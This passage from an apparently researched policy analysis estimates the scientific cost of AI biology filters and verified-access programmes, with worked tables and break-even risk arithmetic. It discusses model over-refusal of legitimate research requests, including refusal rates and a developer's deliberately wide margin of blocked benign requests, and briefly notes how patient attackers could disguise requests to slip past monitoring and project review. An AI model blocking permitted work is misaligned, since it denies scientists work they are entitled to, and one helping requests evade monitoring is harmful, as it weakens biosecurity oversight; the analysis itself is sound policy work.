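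Fixed renewals make access more predictable. A developer might renew a team's ordinary access once a year and review access for a higher-risk project every six months. If a scientist's purpose changes at a random point, she keeps her access for an average of six months under yearly reviews, or three months under six-monthly ones. If each review takes ten hours of staff time, the shorter interval raises the yearly total from 10 to 20 hours per project. Monitoring that detects a suspicious change within a week would shorten the period of access far more. Frequent renewals are therefore better suited to removing finished projects and departed staff than to catching people who have turned to harmful work.

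If access expires on a set date, a slow renewal review can cut off a laboratory before the developer has made a decision. The developer could avoid this by automatically extending access when a laboratory applies on time and has no unresolved alerts.

### What entry costs

The cost of applying, A in the formula, starts with paperwork. Someone has to complete the form, identify the organisation's insider controls, appoint a person to oversee access and get the legal department's approval. Lawyers may focus on a clause that makes the customer cover third parties' claims against OpenAI if someone misuses the customer's access. The clause exempts government bodies that can't lawfully agree to it, but not small charities that can't afford the risk.

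Whether a scientist applies depends on how often the filters block her work. Suppose that applying and running the programme takes 60 hours a year, that access would remove all her blocks, and that she loses 1.8 hours to each block, as in the earlier invented example of workarounds. Access would then save her time overall only if she had at least 34 blocked tasks a year (60/1.8). Before subtracting the 60 hours, a virologist with 200 blocked tasks would save 360 hours, but a hospital scientist with five would save only nine. Forty such hospital scientists would together save 360 hours if their hospital applied once for all of them. None of them has much reason to organise the application alone, so institutional access works best where arranging it is someone's job.

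Small companies may struggle to implement some of the insider controls OpenAI suggests. A company with three employees may not have enough people to separate duties so that no single person controls every sensitive step, and an anonymous reporting channel offers little anonymity when only two colleagues could have used it. OpenAI offers these controls as examples, so it may accept alternatives, but a small company can't know this before it applies. Publishing a shorter set of requirements for small groups would probably bring in more of them.

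Scientists can lose more hours waiting for access than applying for it. A virologist with four blocked tasks a week would lose about 86 hours over a 12-week wait (4 × 12 × 1.8), compared with 60 hours for the application. The hours lost to waiting belong in the first part of the formula, not in A. Scientists also had to wait before they could apply. On 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's programme still admitted only a set of US organisations, so foreign laboratories had no general route to Mythos for more than 12 weeks, whatever their credentials. Even experts with an urgent purpose can face a delay, as the mpox vaccine researchers did with AlphaFold3.

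Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many organisations have applied to its biology programme, how many it has accepted or how long they waited. The OpenAI form gives no decision date and describes no appeal process. Researchers estimating the cost can fill part of this gap by asking a sample of laboratories to record when they started the paperwork, when they submitted it and when their scientists first used the model. The sample should include laboratories that gave up.

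Independent scientists and those in poorer countries face several of these obstacles together. They are harder for a US company to check and may have no legal department to review the contract. Price is another obstacle. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and $40 per million output tokens. A long agent task that uses 20 million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $200, so 50 such tasks a year would cost $10,000. Free use for approved projects would help only after the institution had passed the checks.

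Developers could let other trusted bodies vouch for these scientists, such as a research funder, partner university or national academy that may already know the laboratory and its work. They could also start the scientists on a lower tier, such as a weaker model with fewer filters, and expand access after six months without problems. Both methods rely on the judgement of people outside the company, who would need clear rules about what they are vouching for and what happens if they are wrong.

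### Why credentials do not reveal intent

A degree and a university post show that someone can do biology, but not what she intends to do with it. The cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 strengthen this objection, because the users were scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked them for using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Two of the five cases involved gain-of-function research, which can also be part of legitimate work on preventing disease.

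These cases don't directly test verified access. They occurred between December and August, and Anthropic had only just begun enrolling scientists in its biology programme by late August, so the users almost certainly hadn't come through it. A proper check of identity or institution might have excluded some of them, but others might have had impressive credentials and passed. The cases also can't show how common such use is, because Anthropic could disclose only what it had found.

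Checking credentials still provides some protection. Anthropic judged that its September models could meaningfully help even people with only basic technical training, and verified access keeps that extra help from most of them. A malicious expert may pass the checks, but she already has much of the knowledge. However, strong models also save experts time, so a state programme with qualified staff could gain a good deal from a verified account.

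Monitoring is the most useful reply to the objection because it concerns what people do after they gain access. Verification also makes monitoring more practical because there are fewer people to watch. Suppose an automated check wrongly flags 1% of accounts each month and a human review takes two hours. Monitoring 5,000 verified scientists would produce 50 false alarms and 100 hours of work a month, which a small team could manage, while monitoring ten million public accounts would produce 100,000 false alarms and 200,000 hours of work. But a patient attacker can make each request look normal, and may ask only for help that an honest vaccine laboratory would also need.

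Project approval lets reviewers compare a laboratory's requests with its declared project. If a laboratory says it is developing a test for Lassa virus and then asks how to make influenza spread more easily, the mismatch is obvious. Without a declared project, a reviewer would know only that a virologist had asked about virology. Project approval is much weaker against someone who chooses a cover story close to her real aim. It also burdens honest scientists, whose work often changes direction. The developer could reduce that burden by making projects quick to amend, and could require project approval only for the most dangerous capabilities while giving teams general access to the rest.

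Revocation limits the damage once a developer becomes suspicious, but it can't take back answers a user has already received. It is also easy to evade if another provider will accept the same person. Gounder (2026), a physician, emphasises in the commentary *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily and that "there are no legal guardrails" against such use. A shared list of revoked users would make it harder for them to switch providers, but it would also make a mistaken revocation much more harmful, because an honest virologist could lose access to every leading model at once. Users on such a list would need a way to appeal to someone outside the companies, with a deadline short enough for a wrongly accused scientist to save her project.

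## Comparing access policies with numbers

An estimator can compare access policies by applying the formula for scientific cost to the same group of users under each policy. The example here compares a uniform block, which applies one filter to everyone, with tiered access, which gives half the users a looser filter after vetting. In this example, verifying the right people reduces that cost more than verifying more people does. Weighing the cost against the risk is much harder, because nobody has measured how much a biology filter lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

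### A worked example

Every input is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Legitimate users | 10,000 |
| AI-assisted tasks per user per year | 200 |
| Tasks blocked under the uniform block | 10% |
| Blocked tasks with an adequate substitute | 70% |
| Hours lost on a blocked task without a substitute | 3 |
| Hours lost on a blocked task with a substitute | 0.5 |
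| Users verified under tiered access | 50% |
| Tasks blocked for a verified user | 1% |
| Hours per application | 5 |
| Wait for approval | 2 months |

The users bring 2 million tasks a year, and the uniform block stops 200,000 of them. For 140,000 of these, the user finds a substitute and loses half an hour, which adds up to 70,000 hours. For each of the other 60,000, the user loses three hours, or 180,000 hours in all. The total is 250,000 hours, an average of 1.25 hours per blocked task.

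Under tiered access, 5,000 users, half of all users, apply and face the old filter for two months and the looser one for the remaining ten. The result depends on how blocks are spread across users. If all users are alike, the verified half would account for half of the blocks under the old filter. If the verified half are mostly virologists and protein designers, they might account for 90%. In both cases, verification removes 90% of a user's blocks.

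| Hours lost in the first year | Uniform block | Tiered, all users alike | Tiered, verified half makes 90% of the requests that would be blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified users | 250,000 | 125,000 | 25,000 |
| Verified users, while waiting | – | 20,833 | 37,500 |
| Verified users, after approval | – | 10,417 | 18,750 |
| Applications | – | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Total | 250,000 | 181,250 | 106,250 |

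The developer vets 5,000 people in both tiered cases, but the programme saves about 144,000 hours in one and 69,000 in the other. Vetting everyone would be slightly worse than vetting only the more affected half. The total loss would be 112,500 hours, because the less affected half would spend 25,000 hours on applications to save 18,750. If the developer vetted only the less affected half, the total loss would be 256,250 hours, more than with no programme.

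With these inputs, a user recovers her application time in the first year only if she would otherwise have at least six blocks a year (5 / (1.25 × 0.9 × 10/12) = 5.3). If the 1,000 most affected users accounted for 60% of all blocks, verifying them alone would reduce the total to 142,500 hours, which is lower than the total after verifying 5,000 people at random. Developers can find such users in their logs. If they instead admit whichever institutions have the staff to apply, the result could be closer to the middle column, or worse.

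The saving grows in later years if approval carries over. With no new applications or waiting, the second-year total is 137,500 hours if users are alike and 47,500 if the verified half makes 90% of the requests that would be blocked. A developer would lose much of this saving if it made everyone reapply for each new model.

### Which inputs dominate

The next table changes one input at a time. Tiered access here means the favourable case, with a starting total of 106,250 hours. The ranges are also assumptions, though some draw on evidence. GPT-5.5 refused about 2% to 58% of legitimate requests, depending on the benchmark. The longest wait for laboratory access that Lisa Hensley described to Grant was nine months.

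| Input | Range | Hours lost, uniform block | Hours lost, tiered access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks blocked | 2% to 40% | 50,000 to 1,000,000 | 41,250 to 350,000 |
| Hours lost without a substitute | 1 to 10 | 130,000 to 670,000 | 67,250 to 242,750 |
| Blocked tasks with a substitute | 90% to 40% | 150,000 to 400,000 | 73,750 to 155,000 |
| Hours lost with a substitute | 0.1 to 1 | 194,000 to 320,000 | 88,050 to 129,000 |
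| Wait for approval | 0 to 9 months | No effect | 72,500 to 224,375 |
| Hours per application | 1 to 60 | No effect | 86,250 to 381,250 |
| Verified half's share of would-be blocks | 90% to 10% | No effect | 106,250 to 256,250 |

The size of the loss depends most on the share of tasks blocked, followed by the hours lost when there is no substitute. Neither has much effect on which policy is better. Tiered access remains better unless the uniform block stops fewer than about 1.5% of tasks.

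The choice between policies depends more on the last two inputs. If every user spent 60 hours on an application, the programme would take up more time than it saved. But if each 60-hour application covered a group of 20 scientists, applications would take only 96,250 hours in total. Estimators should therefore measure blocks and substitutes first when they need to know how much science is lost to a filter, but they may learn more from finding out who applies and how long it takes them when they need to choose between policies.

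The share of blocked tasks that have a substitute varies by field. The biologist behind bede.im reports that open-weight models consistently answer his biology prompts, so 70% may be too low for scientists like him. It could be too high for people whose work needs the strongest models.

Changing one input at a time also understates the overall uncertainty. The estimated loss from the uniform block is 7,600 hours if the first four inputs are all at their favourable ends, and 5.1 million hours if all four are at their unfavourable ends. Neither extreme is likely. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a more realistic range by calculating the total thousands of times, each time drawing every input at random from its range. The draws should allow for correlated inputs. Tasks that only the best model can do probably have few substitutes and a high value, so treating those two inputs as independent would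 underestimate the chance of very large losses.

### Setting the cost against the risk

If an hour of a scientist's time costs $100, the uniform block costs $25 million a year. Suppose the harm it is meant to prevent, such as a deliberately caused pandemic, would cost $1 trillion. The block breaks even when:

reduction in the yearly chance of the harm = $25 million / $1 trillion = 0.000025

The block is worthwhile if it lowers the annual risk by more than 0.0025 percentage points, or one chance in 40,000.

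The share of the risk that the block must remove to break even depends on how large the total risk is. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, so the block would have to remove less than a hundredth of the risk to break even. But a quarter of the respondents put the chance at 0.005% or lower. If they are right, the block would have to remove at least half of the total risk, which includes laboratory accidents that the block hardly affects.

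A filter also can't remove more risk than AI adds. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates this added risk for attacks by individuals or very small groups. The estimate multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the likely deaths. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Righetti equates this with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion at $8.75 million per life. At that value, the uniform block would have to prevent only one part in 4,000 of the added harm. These estimates are very uncertain, and Righetti's 90% range for total deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

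These comparisons favor the block because they assume only 10,000 users. With a million, the cost would be $2.5 billion a year, and the block would have to reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points to break even, which is most of the median forecast of 0.3%. The reduction in risk depends on how many attackers the filter stops and whether they can turn to another model, not on the number of honest users. Anyone who counts the cost to every biologist affected by all developers' filters should compare it with the combined benefit of those filters.

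Only the difference between two policies matters when choosing between them. In the favourable case, tiered access costs $10.6 million a year, $14.4 million less than the uniform block. It is the better choice unless loosening the filter for 5,000 vetted people raises the yearly chance of the harm by more than 0.0014 percentage points, or about one in 70,000. This test is harder to pass than it may appear, because the scientists who save the most hours also ask the questions closest to weapons work.

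The same arithmetic works for older biosecurity rules. Brickley reported first-year costs for the select agent rules that add up to between $35 million and $1.1 billion. If the harm would cost $1 trillion, the rules would have had to lower its chance that year by between 0.0035 and 0.11 percentage points to break even. This leaves out indirect costs, such as the work lost when laboratories give up. No published study appears to have measured a biosecurity rule's full cost to science and its reduction in risk in the same units.

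### Why both sides are uncertain

The $100 an hour covers what it costs to employ a scientist, but her work may be worth far more to society. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that a dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. If the same multiple applied to the hours lost, the uniform block would cost $1.75 billion a year, and the break-even point would rise to 0.175 percentage points. Both figures are probably too high, because scientists can cut their least valuable work when they lose time. Even so, valuing hours at their social value instead of a wage can change the result more than changing most of the inputs in the table.

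Delayed treatments could also cause many deaths. Suppose a new treatment would save 5,000 lives a year and a block delays it by two weeks. About 190 more people would die, a loss of $1.7 billion at Righetti's value per life. If one blocked task in a million causes such a delay, as assumed earlier, the uniform block would cause one every five years on average. The expected loss would be about $340 million a year, more than 13 times the value of the lost hours. Nobody knows whether one in a million is roughly right. Restrictions may also increase the risk they are meant to reduce if they slow research on defences.

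The reduction in risk is even less certain. Anterola and colleagues explain that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records, but there have been effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks. Estimates of biological risk therefore rely on experts' reasoning about events with almost no precedent.

That reasoning has led forecasters both to overestimate and to underestimate AI. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which 5.2% of novices with AI models completed the core tasks. The median prediction was 27%, and virologists did worst, at 40%. Of the 65 who replied again after learning the result, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. In an earlier survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large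 language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought a model would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

The same survey comes closest to estimating the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if several protections were also in place. That drop of 0.85 percentage points is 340 times the break-even point for the uniform block. But the protections included keeping the strongest models' weights private, preventing users from getting around safeguards, and legally requiring companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The survey doesn't show how much of the drop would come from a biology filter on one company's model. Its scenario also assumed far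 more help from AI than Active Site's trial found with 2025 models.

A filter on a general-purpose model also doesn't restrict specialised tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. An attacker who could use those tools would lose less from the filter, though many of the tools take more skill to use than a chatbot.

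Finally, the $1 trillion could be far too low. A pandemic that killed 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost about $700 trillion at Righetti's value per life. The uniform block would then break even at a reduction 700 times smaller, and even the version with a million users would need a cut of less than 0.0004 percentage points. Clancy found that whether faster science in general is a good idea also depends on the choice of worst case. Leaving aside the collapse of civilisation, the benefits of science easily outweigh the forecast harm from engineered pandemics. Once Clancy includes the risk of extinction, the answer depends on how much the long-run future is worth and whose forecasts to trust. Domain experts put the yearly risk about 140 times as high as superforecasters did.

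### The dispute over the burden of proof

When the evidence can't settle whether a restriction is worthwhile, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. Developers, biologists and biosecurity researchers have disagreed about which side that should be.

Anthropic accepted many false positives at Fable 5's launch because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It had found in tests that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic had taken this approach before. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company calling its protections for Claude Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional".

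Developers have good reason to act before proof arrives, because they can loosen a filter within weeks but nobody can undo a pandemic. If the harm is as large as $1 trillion, even a very small reduction in risk justifies a good deal of lost time. But that doesn't settle how wide the filter should be. Suppose that widening it doubles the share of requests it blocks from 10% to 20%, and that almost all the extra requests are harmless. The widening costs another $25 million a year, so it has to lower the risk by a further 0.0025 percentage points to be worthwhile, whatever the first 10% achieved. Anthropic's "safety margin" of very probably benign requests needs to be justified by the risk reduction it adds.

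An anonymous biologist made the opposite case in June, while Fable 5 was offline. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on cremieux.xyz, the biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so "the burden of proof lies rightfully upon the claimant" who wants strong government regulation. On this view, anyone proposing special limits on AI has to show that its balance of benefit and harm is unusually bad. The biologist also objects that outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's tests of biological risk, and argues that because of Chinese models, any such regulation would amount to a delay of less than a year.

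The complaint about secrecy has some merit, since a developer is asking scientists to accept limits on their research based on evidence they can't check. The biologist also examined BioMysteryBench, a biology test that Anthropic released, and reports several errors, including a question about a human organ that used data from mouse genes. These errors are a reason for outside review, but they are only weak evidence about the confidential tests, which the biologist had not seen.

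The post's main scientific argument is that slow experiments, more than a shortage of intelligence, hold back progress in biology. If the biologist is right, a model adds less to a weapons programme than Anthropic fears, but blocking a request also sets back an honest laboratory less than biologists fear. An estimator who uses this argument to lower the estimate of risk should also lower v, the average loss from a blocked task without a substitute.

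The public evidence supports the developers more than it did when the sceptics first made their case. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called the existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggested AI could help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, though larger studies were needed to confirm this. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that the strongest models' scores on risky biology tasks keep rising even when refusals count against them.

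Many biosecurity researchers take the danger seriously but want narrower restrictions. Righetti writes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and compares targeted safeguards with requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security helped write a proposal to control certain biological data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), she said the concern was models trained on data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude. She said this in February, before much stronger models came out in the summer, so she might now worry more about general-purpose models.

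In the worked example, a better-targeted filter that blocked 3% of everyone's tasks instead of 10% would cut the loss to 75,000 hours. That is less than under tiered access, and nobody would have to apply. Any filter that blocked fewer than 4.25% of tasks would lose fewer hours than the tiered programme in its first year. Combining the 3% filter with verification for the most affected half would reduce the loss further, to about 49,000 hours. However, a narrower filter answers more requests from everyone, including people whom a vetting programme would reject. The 3% filter saves $17.5 million a year compared with the uniform block, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm by less than 0.00175 percentage points.

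A break-even calculation needs a best estimate of both the cost and the risk, so it doesn't place the burden of proof on either side. In practice, it is probably fairest to ask each side for the evidence it can collect. Developers have the logs and the unrestricted models, so they should have to justify each subject that a filter covers, to outside reviewers if the details are too dangerous to publish. Scientists should document the work they had to delay or abandon. A developer that restricts a subject before it has good evidence could set a deadline for either producing that evidence or narrowing the filter.
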